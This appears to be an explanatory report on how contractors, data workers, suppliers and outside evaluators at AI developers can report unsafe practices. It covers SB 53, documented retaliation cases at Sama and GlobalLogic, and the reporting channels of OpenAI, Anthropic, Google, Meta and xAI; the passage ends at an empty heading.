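# How contractors, data workers and suppliers can report unsafe practices at AI developers

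## Who works for AI developers without being employed by them?

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, depend on many people they do not employ. These outside workers write and label the material from which models learn, rate the models' answers, filter out violent or illegal content, and attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Those who write, label, rate or filter are data workers, also called annotators or raters. Some outside workers are self-employed, some work for an agency, and many work for a supplier, a company that sells labour or services to developers. They can see things in their work that the public never sees, such as a test result that the developer left out of its published safety report. How they can report such things, and what protects them if they do, depends on rules that companies and lawmakers mostly wrote with employees in mind.

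### The vocabulary of whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger in an organisation that you learned about through your work. An internal channel is a reporting route run by the developer or supplier, or on its behalf, such as a manager, an ethics hotline or a web form. An external channel leads to a public authority, such as a labour inspectorate or a state's attorney general. Talking to a journalist does not count as using either channel.

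Retaliation is punishment for making a report. Employees who face it are usually dismissed or demoted. Outside workers can get fewer assignments or have their accounts closed, and suppliers can lose their contracts. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI systems, does not protect everyone who may use the reporting channel it requires. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that an employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers only those with "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, be punished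 for it and have no claim under that ban. Outside workers have even less protection, because the law covers only employees.

### Six positions outside the developer

How exposed a person is after reporting depends largely on who pays them, who instructs them and who can end their work. The table shows the usual arrangement for each position, though individual contracts differ.

| Position | Who pays | Who gives instructions | Who can end the work |
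|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed contractor hired directly | The developer | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Agency worker | The agency, out of the developer's fee | Mostly the developer's staff | The agency, or the developer by sending the worker back |
| Supplier's employee | The supplier | The supplier's team leaders, to the developer's specification | The supplier, or the developer by cutting the contract |
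| Worker of a subcontractor or online task platform | The subcontractor or platform, often per task | Written guidelines and automated checks, with limits that the client sets | The subcontractor or platform, or the client by withdrawing the project |
| Outside evaluator | The developer, another funder, or nobody | The evaluator, within the terms of access | The developer, by withdrawing access |
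| The supplier itself | The developer | The developer, through the contract | The developer |

**Self-employed contractors** are often the closest to safety work. According to LawAI, developers of the most advanced models frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and commonly hire them for long engagements, including some in management. These contractors could notice that a bad result in an internal draft is missing from the public version, or that security is weak around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They have little power in the relationship because the developer can decline to renew their contracts.

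**Agency staff** may use the developer's offices and systems every day while another company pays them. Contract staff became the majority of Google's global workforce in 2018, according to SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals, though that count covers all jobs, not only those in AI. An agency worker could notice lax access controls, or see managers loosen the guidelines for raters so that fewer of a model's answers count as harmful.

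**A supplier's employees** answer to the supplier's team leaders, but the developer can also control their work. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes the night shift of a Kenyan woman at Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied data workers to Meta. One program recorded her attendance for Sama, while Meta's own system logged everything from bathroom breaks to daily output. That is one worker's account, but Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, describes similar control, through Meta's software, over moderators at the IT services company Cognizant. These employees are well placed to see harmful or private material entering a training set. A quality auditor among them could also see someone alter labels afterwards to reach an accuracy target.

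**Platform workers** see less of a developer's work, and they may not know which developer it is. Dias (2026) found in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that job listings very commonly omit the final client and give the project a nickname. Workers often must also sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to share information. Platforms generally pay per task, and only if the client approves the result, as Silva explains in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO. The tasks can still be revealing. Contractors on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described collecting material from Facebook and Instagram profiles, some of which appeared to belong to minors, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*.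 A source familiar with the company told reporters that the tasks did not involve private accounts.

**An outside evaluator** is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, that tests a model with access the developer grants. Evaluators could learn that a developer left out an alarming result, allowed too little time for testing, or released a different version from the one they tested. Some take no money from the developer, which helps their independence but means they have nothing resembling a job that employment law could protect. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. A few months before California's governor signed the law, an expert group he had convened called for "safe harbors", meaning legal shelter for people who test models from outside, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

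**The supplier** can report too. Its managers see across teams and projects, so they may recognise a pattern in problems that a single annotator takes to be temporary. But a supplier that reports a client risks losing much of its income. Silva found that a single client can account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue. Google accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the revenue of Appen, an Australian data company, when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then cut 13.5 million US dollars in costs and at least 100 staff. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and there is no evidence that it was punishing a report, but the episode shows how much losing one customer can cost a supplier. Suppliers do have some power of their own. Cognizant chose to leave Meta's moderation work in 2020, partly because of bad publicity about conditions at its Arizona site, though Ahmad notes that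 leaving was expensive. Much of its workforce in Hyderabad then moved to another large subcontractor.

### How many people, and which suppliers?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work for AI developers without being their employees. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Researchers therefore work from partial data, some of it from companies with an interest in the result.

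Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. The consultancy adjusted for people who work on several platforms at once, but it relied partly on Scale AI's data. The National reported in *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) that Scale AI also commissioned the study. Google publishes no figure for its contracted AI workers, but The Nation (2025) carried an estimate of as many as 12,000 across seven to ten contractors, from a woman who works with the raters.

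Worldwide estimates are even less precise. Glenn Danas, a lawyer who represents AI gig workers, told reporters that hundreds of thousands of people do this kind of work. The largest recent claim comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". He was announcing a 750-million-dollar funding round and did not say how many had worked in any given month. Mercor also claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of its talent pool, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. If that rate applied to the five million, only 50,000 to 100,000 people would have been accepted, so the five million figure is probably closer to a count of sign-ups than of people who have worked.

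The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* gives a much larger estimate of 154 to 435 million online gig workers, but that includes every kind of freelance work done over the internet. None of these estimates covers outside evaluators. Several hundred thousand people a year seems a cautious estimate for paid data work for AI, and the upper limit is unknown.

The people who hire them fall into a few broad types:

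- Outsourcing companies, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, typically run offices with shifts and supervisors.
- Crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker and Amazon Mechanical Turk, pass small tasks to a large pool of self-employed people.
- Expert networks, such as Mercor and Surge, recruit lawyers, programmers, doctors and other specialists for harder tasks.
- Staffing firms place people in a developer's own teams.

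Some developers also run their own task platform and recruit workers for it through suppliers, as Microsoft does with UHRS. The types overlap. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing company, while GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German government's development agency, lists it among the platforms. Two people working through the same supplier may therefore have quite different contracts and rights.

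Silva traced at least 30 of these intermediaries to five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count relies on public sources, so the real number is probably higher.

### One chain, and the trouble with "report it to your employer"

A subcontracting chain is the series of contracts between the developer and the person who does the work. One well-documented chain runs through GlobalLogic, an engineering company whose "super raters" check and rewrite the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries:

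Google (developer) → GlobalLogic (supplier) → staffing contractor → rater

GlobalLogic at first paid its full-time super raters 28 to 32 dollars an hour. It later hired new workers through third-party contractors at 18 to 22 dollars an hour, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. These contractors added a third link to the chain, after Google and GlobalLogic.

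Suppose a rater at the end of this chain sees colleagues approve medical answers without checking them because they are short of time. The usual advice would be to tell their employer, the staffing contractor, but it has no part in Gemini and probably nobody who could judge the problem. GlobalLogic runs the project and could slow the work down, but it has sold those ratings to Google and has a reason not to disclose defects. Google could recheck the data and correct the model, but it may not accept any responsibility for the rater. Each company can plausibly point to another. Silva notes that when data workers went to court, Google and Meta denied being their employer and pointed to their suppliers. African participants in GIZ's consultations similarly complained that layers of subcontracting made it hard to tell who was responsible for wages or grievances.

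The law is unsettled even for shorter chains. On April 8, 2026 the US National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise, ruled that Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Joint employers share enough control over the same staff to share an employer's duties. Google intends to appeal, as Smith reported in *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (2026). The ruling concerns only the duty to bargain with a union, so it would not by itself settle which company's hotline the Accenture staff should call about an unsafe model.

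Developers can retaliate through the same chain, and this is hard to recognise. A developer can send less work to a team it finds troublesome without dismissing anyone. The people at the bottom see an empty task queue, as they would in an ordinary quiet week. In April 2026 Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant after Meta gave notice on its contract, and the workers have been left to argue about the reason.

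### Safety reports and complaints about pay

A report about AI safety concerns danger from the system to the people who use it or are affected by it, while a complaint about pay and conditions concerns harm to the worker. Many cases are clearly one or the other. Unpaid overtime is a labour matter, and a concealed test result is a safety matter however well the workers are paid. The distinction matters because different authorities handle each kind and apply different tests. SB 53, for instance, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, which a wage dispute would not meet.

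Working conditions and AI safety overlap most where the pace of work determines the quality of the data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of the respondents given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The two groups conclude that these conditions lead to riskier AI systems. That is plausible, but the survey is small, it records what workers believe, and the study did not compare the resulting labels with carefully made ones.

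Pay rules can also discourage raters from checking answers properly. A communications specialist told bianet that the client on her project, a leading AI lab, sharply cut the time for each task, and that she then got no pay for tasks that ran over. Distressing material is also both a labor and a safety concern, since it can injure the moderator and shows what has gone into the training set.

A worker with this kind of problem has two things to report, their own losses and the ratings that people rushed. A report that mentions only the losses will probably end up with human resources. The company might then pay for the extra minutes, but the rushed ratings would still be in the training data.

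## What have outside workers reported, and what happened next?

In six documented cases, outside workers raised concerns about work for Google or Meta. In three, people lost their jobs after speaking up, and in a fourth the workers sued after losing theirs. It is harder to show that they lost their jobs because they spoke up, since the companies usually gave a different reason or none. Most of the workers were complaining about their own treatment, and only two of the cases were mainly about harm to the public.

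### A rater's letter about Google Bard

In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen wrote to the US Congress about the pace at which he and his colleagues had to complete ratings. He argued that this pace would make Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, a "faulty" and "dangerous" product, according to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot.

Members of Congress can question a company in public, but they have no duty to investigate a letter and they do not inspect AI products. The warning was also a prediction, so an official would have needed examples to act on it, such as a task's instructions, the minutes allowed, and an answer that a rater approved without time to check. A rater may remember some of that, but a confidentiality agreement probably covers much of it. Slashdot's account is brief and second-hand, so it supports little beyond the letter's existence and its main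 claim.

### Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Sama did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). Moderators reviewed material that might break Facebook's rules, which could mean viewing hours of graphic violence or sexual abuse. One moderator, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe for his safety, had taught science to university students.

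Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, went to court in May 2022 (Internazionale, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, 2026). He alleges poor working conditions, too little mental health support and retaliation for trying to organise his colleagues (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*).

The accusations against Sama and Meta also cover recruitment. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks lawsuits against companies, summarises a claim that misleading job adverts drew people into moderation without warning them what it involved. The claim also includes an allegation of human trafficking, that Sama brought in workers from other parts of Africa under false pretences. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Meta's lawyers asked the court to remove the company from the case.

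In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued, this time after losing their jobs. They argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that, according to the moderators' filing, Sama never issued a redundancy notice. They also alleged in it that Majorel, another outsourcing company that took on moderation, avoided hiring former Sama staff because Meta had told it to.

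If that is true, these moderators lost both their jobs and the chance to do the same work for the next supplier, which a moderator would normally hope for when a supplier loses a contract. A developer that can block such moves could shut a troublesome worker out of the whole trade. This is still only an allegation. In October 2026, a case brought by 184 former moderators, which includes claims of unlawful dismissal and union-busting, was before Nairobi's employment court.

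Meta argued that a Kenyan labour court could not rule against a foreign company and that it had never employed the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal decided that Meta could face proceedings in the country, but did not decide whether the moderators' accusations were true. Outside court, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance had formed a union in May 2023.

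Some moderators believe politicians then took the companies' side. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that his government had changed the law so that nobody could take them to court again, according to Internazionale. In August 2026 parliament approved changes to a business bill that would make outsourcing companies answer for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Internazionale interprets this to mean that Meta and any other client would be relieved of legal responsibility. It is unclear whether the changes could affect cases already in court.

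Perrigo (2026) reported on November 9, 2026, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. Sama blamed the lawsuits, though it had also lost its Meta contract that spring. Moderators who win against Sama may find little money left to pay them, which makes the claim against Meta more important. Later that month the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that follows the technology industry in Africa, called for compensation, investigations of the companies involved and tighter rules for outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

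### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

The dispute over Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses began with a different group of Sama workers, annotators in Nairobi who labelled images and video to improve the glasses' AI assistant. In late February 2026 they told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, what they had seen in that material.

Some annotators had seen wearers of Meta's AI glasses using the toilet or having sex. One described a man who left his glasses on a table, where they filmed his wife undressing, according to Futurism's *Meta Had the Worst Possible Response*. Fortune (2026) reported that others saw sensitive financial documents. The journalists also interviewed current and former Meta employees, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*, so the story did not depend on the annotators alone.

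The annotators believed many of the people in the footage did not know that anyone could see it. Meta could have known, since it owned the system and supplied the footage, and its terms of service mention human review in some cases. The annotators had little reason to expect a good response if they complained at work. One told the newspapers, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." Sama also banned personal devices in the office to prevent leaks, according to Business Standard (2026). The ban would have made it hard to keep evidence.

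The early coverage needs two qualifications. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains that the annotators saw images sent to the AI assistant, not the ordinary photos and videos that the glasses save to a phone. Wearers sometimes triggered the assistant by accident, which would explain why people appeared not to know that they were recording. Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta* quotes a Sama worker who lost his job, whom it calls Kamau. He confirmed that the project handled intimate footage but thought that people had exaggerated the problem.

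Consent is also in dispute. Meta says that people review this material only with users' clear permission, and Fortune describes the footage as coming from people who opted in to sharing data. But The Decoder says that, under Meta's terms, the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video, Meta can share this data with third parties, and users cannot switch the processing off. Even a wearer who agreed to all of this could not have consented for the woman in the bedroom.

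Public authorities responded fairly quickly. Britain's data protection regulator contacted Meta, and its Kenyan counterpart announced an investigation. Users filed a lawsuit in a US federal court soon after the story appeared. On August 31 the plaintiffs extended it to bystanders whom the glasses had allegedly recorded, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). If the lawsuit succeeds, any compensation would go to buyers and bystanders, not to the annotators who brought the footage to light.

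The annotators lost the project as a result. Meta ended its contract with Sama about two months after the story, and Sama made 1,108 workers redundant in April. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Staff, some of whom had never worked on the glasses, had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

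It is unclear whether Meta ended the contract in retaliation. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but its public statement did not name the standard. Sama replied that nobody had ever notified it of a failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had talked to people on the project, told the BBC that Meta must have meant "standards of secrecy".

Kamau said Sama had told its staff that from 2026 contracts would last one or two months instead of a year. He also said many people had already lost their jobs since January. The Meta work therefore seems to have become less secure before the newspapers published anything. But according to Kamau, former workers also passed confidential information to journalists, and Meta suspended the project and then left once the story came out. The leak most likely ended a relationship that was already weakening. The public statements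 don't show whether Meta objected to the leak itself or to what it revealed about Sama's work.

Kamau's financial loss was considerable. He had earned a little under 250 euros a month before tax, compared with about 50 in his previous job as a security guard. Many of his colleagues were moving back in with their parents. A supplier's worker who is thinking of speaking to a reporter therefore has reason to consider the whole office's jobs as well as their own.

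### Raters of Google's AI at GlobalLogic

Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, was among the first 25 super raters that GlobalLogic assigned to Google's AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how he became one of the best-known organisers among them. On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members used the company's chat channels to send a survey on pay and conditions to all 1,800 colleagues. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned use of those channels during working hours.

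At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged the raters to keep chatting about films, books and pets, but said that money, days off and benefits were not suitable subjects. The next day Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, the Japanese group that owns GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by one o'clock that afternoon Levario had lost his job.

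Levario complained to his employer's parent company, as people often advise, but his employer replied instead. A complaint to a parent company offers little protection if the parent simply passes it down to the subsidiary. The speed of his dismissal makes a link to the complaint plausible, but he was also in conflict with the company over the union campaign, so the timing does not show which activity was the cause. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

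When a manager announced heavier workloads, Michael Bailey, another super rater, told his team that it would be nice if his laid-off colleagues were still there to help. GlobalLogic called him to a disciplinary meeting, where a leader told him that his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a bad effect. Bailey recorded the meeting with consent and posted the recording in a private chat for union members. A leader got into the chat and found it, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey as well. The company also fired a third worker after she warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join a union.

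Levario and Bailey both complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which at the time had too few members to decide cases. Google said the raters worked for Hitachi and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, which seems to have encouraged the organising that the company was trying to limit.

These were mostly labour disputes, but the restrictions also affected the work on Google's AI. Content moderators at GlobalLogic could no longer ask each other too many questions, although the company expected 97 per cent accuracy from them. Some of them helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, including child sexual abuse. Moderators who cannot discuss a doubtful case with a colleague will probably make more mistakes on the cases where judgement matters most, though nobody appears to have measured whether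 they did.

A larger round of cuts came in August 2025, when more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in March 2024, learned of his dismissal by email. When he asked why, the company told him only that the project was winding down. Workers said the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

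This allegation is weaker than Levario's and Bailey's because the accounts do not connect most of the dismissed workers with any particular complaint. There were also commercial reasons for the cuts. Workers told reporters that GlobalLogic had been replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones, and internal documents that Wired saw suggest it was using raters to train a system that could take over the rating. A company could save money and get rid of critics in the same round of cuts, and only its selection records would show whom it chose and why. The comparison below therefore leaves out the August cuts.

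### How the cases compare

| Case | Main concern | Where the workers took it |
|---|---|---|
| Motaung, 2022 | Conditions and psychological harm | A Kenyan court |
| Former Facebook moderators, from 2023 | Dismissal and working conditions | A Kenyan court |
| Appen rater, 2023 | Danger to users of a chatbot | The US Congress |
| Levario, 2025 | Dispute over pay, conditions and the right to discuss them | The supplier's parent company, then the US labour board |
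| Bailey, 2025 | Workload after job cuts | His team and fellow union members, then the US labour board |
| Sama annotators, 2026 | Privacy of the people filmed | Two newspapers |

All six cases eventually reached a public body. Motaung, the other moderators and the Appen rater took their concerns to one themselves. Levario and Bailey turned to the labour board only after GlobalLogic had fired them. The annotators went to the press, and the data protection regulators responded to the news coverage. The Outlier contractors' accounts of collecting social media profiles also became known through the press.

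Workers in the last three cases in the table lost their jobs, as did the moderators who sued in 2023, making four cases out of six. Motaung also alleges retaliation, and the Appen letter offers no evidence either way. The moderators lost their work before they sued, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the losses. They say they lost it because they tried to form a union. In the last three cases in the table, workers raised a concern while employed and their jobs ended within weeks or months.

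The companies acted much faster than the authorities. Levario lost his job about four hours after human resources answered him, and the annotators lost theirs within two months. The former moderators were still in court more than three years after the 2023 lawsuit. Even workers who eventually win will have gone without that income for years.

The two cases that were mainly about the public, the Appen letter and the glasses, give a little evidence of how developers treat safety reports from outside workers. Neither shows a developer receiving such a report through its own channel and dealing with it. The glasses case does show that a press report can bring regulators in quickly when they already cover the subject, as they do with personal data. It is less obvious who should receive a warning that a chatbot will give dangerous answers.

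### The reports that never become public

These cases are weak evidence of how often reporting goes badly. If a rater tells a team leader that a task has faulty instructions and the leader corrects them, nobody files a lawsuit or calls a journalist. Companies rarely publish such successes, and confidentiality agreements may stop workers from describing them. Public cases are therefore much more likely than others to involve conflict and dismissal.

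Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor who worked on filtering abusive material, received a waiver that acknowledged the risk to her mental health. She refused to sign it, and the company seems to have dropped the matter. Her working conditions did not change, but she still had her job when Fraizer interviewed her for an article about the union. Her refusal would probably have remained unknown without the union campaign.

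Some failures also never become public. Sawyer described a "culture of fear" in which people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working. Some workers in that position will decide not to report. Others may report, lose their assignments and never learn why, particularly on platforms where an empty task queue is normal. The real rate of retaliation could be lower or higher than the public cases suggest.

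The public cases are also a narrow sample of outside workers. The Nairobi moderators and the GlobalLogic raters had union support, and the annotators had reporters who were willing to protect their names. All of the workers came from suppliers. None was an outside evaluator or a contractor hired directly by a developer, although those are the people most likely to see a concealed test result. No supplier reported its own client in any of the six cases. Evaluators, direct contractors and suppliers may raise fewer concerns, have their concerns handled better, or have more to lose by speaking publicly. The known cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

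## Which company reporting channels are open to outside workers?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each have an internal channel that at least some outside workers seem able to use. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also has one, but its policy is not public and the company's known statements mention only employees. Besides permission to use a channel, an annotator needs to know which developer the work is for and needs protection from both the supplier that employs them and the developer that receives the report.

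### What each developer offers

The entries for OpenAI come from its own policies. Those for the other four developers rely mainly on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, rates nine AI companies. They also use what the companies said about themselves in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). "Unknown" means the company has not made this information public. "Not checked" means the sources used for the table do not cover it, so the company may well have published a rule.

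| Developer | Open to outside workers? | Subjects | Anonymous reports? | Who looks into them? | Are suppliers forbidden to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, but often after they have told their own employer | Misconduct and AI safety | Yes, and OpenAI can send messages back | Compliance, with other teams or specialists | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, according to its survey answers | Breaches of its safety policy, and wider safety concerns according to the survey | Yes, and Anthropic can send messages back | A team that needs no management approval | Not checked |
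| Google | Yes, but contractors have fewer channels | Breaches of law and AI safety concerns | Yes | A team that needs no management approval | Not checked |
| Meta | Probably, but the full policy is not public | Breaches of its code, with a separate AI procedure in preparation | Yes, for employees, in the planned AI procedure | Senior AI managers, in the planned procedure | Not checked |
| xAI | Unknown | Breaches of law | Yes, but without specified technical safeguards | A team that needs no management approval | Not checked |

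Microsoft is missing because neither the index nor the survey rates it, but the Future of Life Institute names it among the large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics.

**Google** describes its whistleblowing policy as public because anyone can read its Code of Conduct. The code's reporting channels and ban on retaliation cover employees and what Google calls its extended workforce. But Google also has several internal whistleblowing policies, and the Future of Life Institute found no public policy at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An agency worker at DeepMind could therefore learn from the code that they may report concerns, but not which channels are closed to them.

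**Meta**'s Code of Conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the public cannot access. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that the policy is available to "all Meta Personnel", but it is unclear whether that includes annotators employed by a supplier. Meta is also preparing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Meta's description of the procedure mentions only employees, although an outside evaluator might be the one who finds a breach.

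**Anthropic** has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments for increasingly capable models. It updated the reporting policy in March 2026. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page describes three channels for employees: one for emergencies, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the safety policy. But Anthropic said in the survey that contractors face no restrictions, so a contractor would do well to ask which description is right before relying on the forum.

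A developer's promise to protect contractors and suppliers' staff usually covers only the developer's own actions. Google could keep its promise while a staffing agency dismissed the person who reported. To prevent that, a developer has to ban retaliation in its rules for suppliers, as OpenAI has done.

### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI (2026) applies its Raising Concerns Policy to employees, its extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which would include freelance red-teamers and agency raters. People can report anonymously through its Integrity Line, a hotline and web form. But when it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) described the line as a service for employees, so a contractor who read only the announcement could think they couldn't use it.

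How OpenAI handles a report depends on whether it classes the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of its AI policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally sends an update within 30 days. It may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of case, including those involving retaliation.

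OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards or dangerous model behaviour, but does not consider these reviews formal investigations. Compliance staff and specialists ask whether the right people made the relevant decision with enough information. They may let the decision stand or refer it to senior management or the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to say when the review has ended, but it sets no deadline. A rater who reports a dangerous answer could therefore wait longer for an update than one who reports a fraudulent expense claim.

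In a footnote to the misconduct rules in its policy, OpenAI tells extended workers to "report concerns to your primary employer first" if the matter involves no OpenAI employee and is not an emergency. The passage on AI safety has no similar instruction, so a rater could reasonably take a safety concern straight to OpenAI. But the footnote refers to "concerns" in general, and a cautious rater might think it covers safety too.

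OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct, updated on 15 October 2026, makes it easier to defend reporting directly to OpenAI. Suppliers may not prevent or discourage anyone from reporting to OpenAI or a public authority, and may not punish people who report breaches in good faith. They must also open their own reporting channels to agency, subcontracted and platform workers. The footnote about telling the employer first is easiest to reconcile with the code if it is advice rather than a condition.

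The code also covers data work. Workers must be able to pause, refuse or escalate a task that is psychologically unsafe or outside what they agreed to do, without retaliation or loss of legally required pay. Suppliers may not hide safety-relevant defects in the data, use productivity software to punish people, or require workers to conceal concerns to meet performance targets.

These rules would forbid much of the treatment that annotators and raters have described at other developers' suppliers, but they are hard to enforce. OpenAI "may take appropriate action" if a supplier persistently breaks the code, but if OpenAI ended the contract, the workers who complained could lose their jobs along with everyone else. Although suppliers must notify OpenAI of a security incident within 48 hours, they need only investigate a worker's report "promptly". "Relevant" suppliers further down the chain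 must also adopt the code, but which ones count as relevant is open to argument.

A worker may also be unable to enforce these promises in court. Company policies create no enforceable rights unless they expressly say so, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Some statutes give outside workers rights separate from these promises.

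### How a concern can get lost on the way up

Suppose an annotator at a subcontractor of one of OpenAI's suppliers rates whether a model's answers about toxic chemicals are harmful. Her team lead tells the group to mark borderline answers as harmless because the client has complained that raters disagree too often. She thinks the instruction will teach the model to give dangerous answers.

**The team lead** is the obvious person to tell, and may withdraw the instruction. But the team lead gave the instruction, probably has to meet a target for agreement between raters, and may decide who gets work next week, so the annotator could lose her place on the project before anyone else hears of the problem. On a task platform she may have only a support form, and if the platform closes her account, she will probably lose access to the instructions she needs as evidence.

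**The supplier's management** could find out whether other teams received the same instruction. To report it, though, managers would have to tell a customer, perhaps their largest, that they had sold it faulty ratings. OpenAI's code requires suppliers to disclose such defects, but OpenAI may have no way of noticing if a supplier doesn't. In this case, the subcontractor's management would also have to be willing to speak up.

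**The developer's vendor manager**, who handles the supplier's contract, may be the first person at OpenAI to hear of an annotator's concern. By then the warning may have become a short message about rating quality. A vendor manager who sees only that message could ask for more consistent ratings, which would encourage the practice that worried the annotator. OpenAI expects its managers to pass concerns on promptly, but a manager who doesn't recognise a safety concern won't pass it on as one.

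She could bypass all three and use OpenAI's Integrity Line, a public website. But if a project nickname hides OpenAI's name from her, she has no reason to look there. The code bans suppliers from discouraging direct reports but doesn't explicitly require them to tell workers who the client is. If she does use the line, giving the nickname, the date and the wording of the instruction would probably help OpenAI trace the project.

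Her report could still go unanswered, since she cannot count on the 30-day update for a safety concern. If she reports anonymously, OpenAI can reach her only through the line, so she has to keep checking it for questions. If she misses one, OpenAI may drop the matter for lack of detail, and she may think it ignored her.

### The channel that California requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports that their activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that they have broken the frontier AI law. The Future of Life Institute lists a matching provision in Illinois's SB 315.

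The developer must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. These duties make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report. To update an anonymous person every month, the developer needs a system that carries messages in both directions, so a telephone hotline that only takes messages would not be enough.

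SB 53 does not require developers to open their reporting channels to anyone beyond the safety staff it covers, so a developer could comply with a channel that contractors cannot use. OpenAI opens its Integrity Line to other people as well. The annotator in the example could use it, but would have no legal right to the monthly updates that an OpenAI safety researcher would receive.

The subject matter is also narrow, since intimate footage in a training set or a batch of rushed ratings would be serious but would not normally amount to a catastrophic risk. Even if California extended access to outside workers, most of the problems annotators have reported so far would still need another route.

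### How outside groups rate the channels

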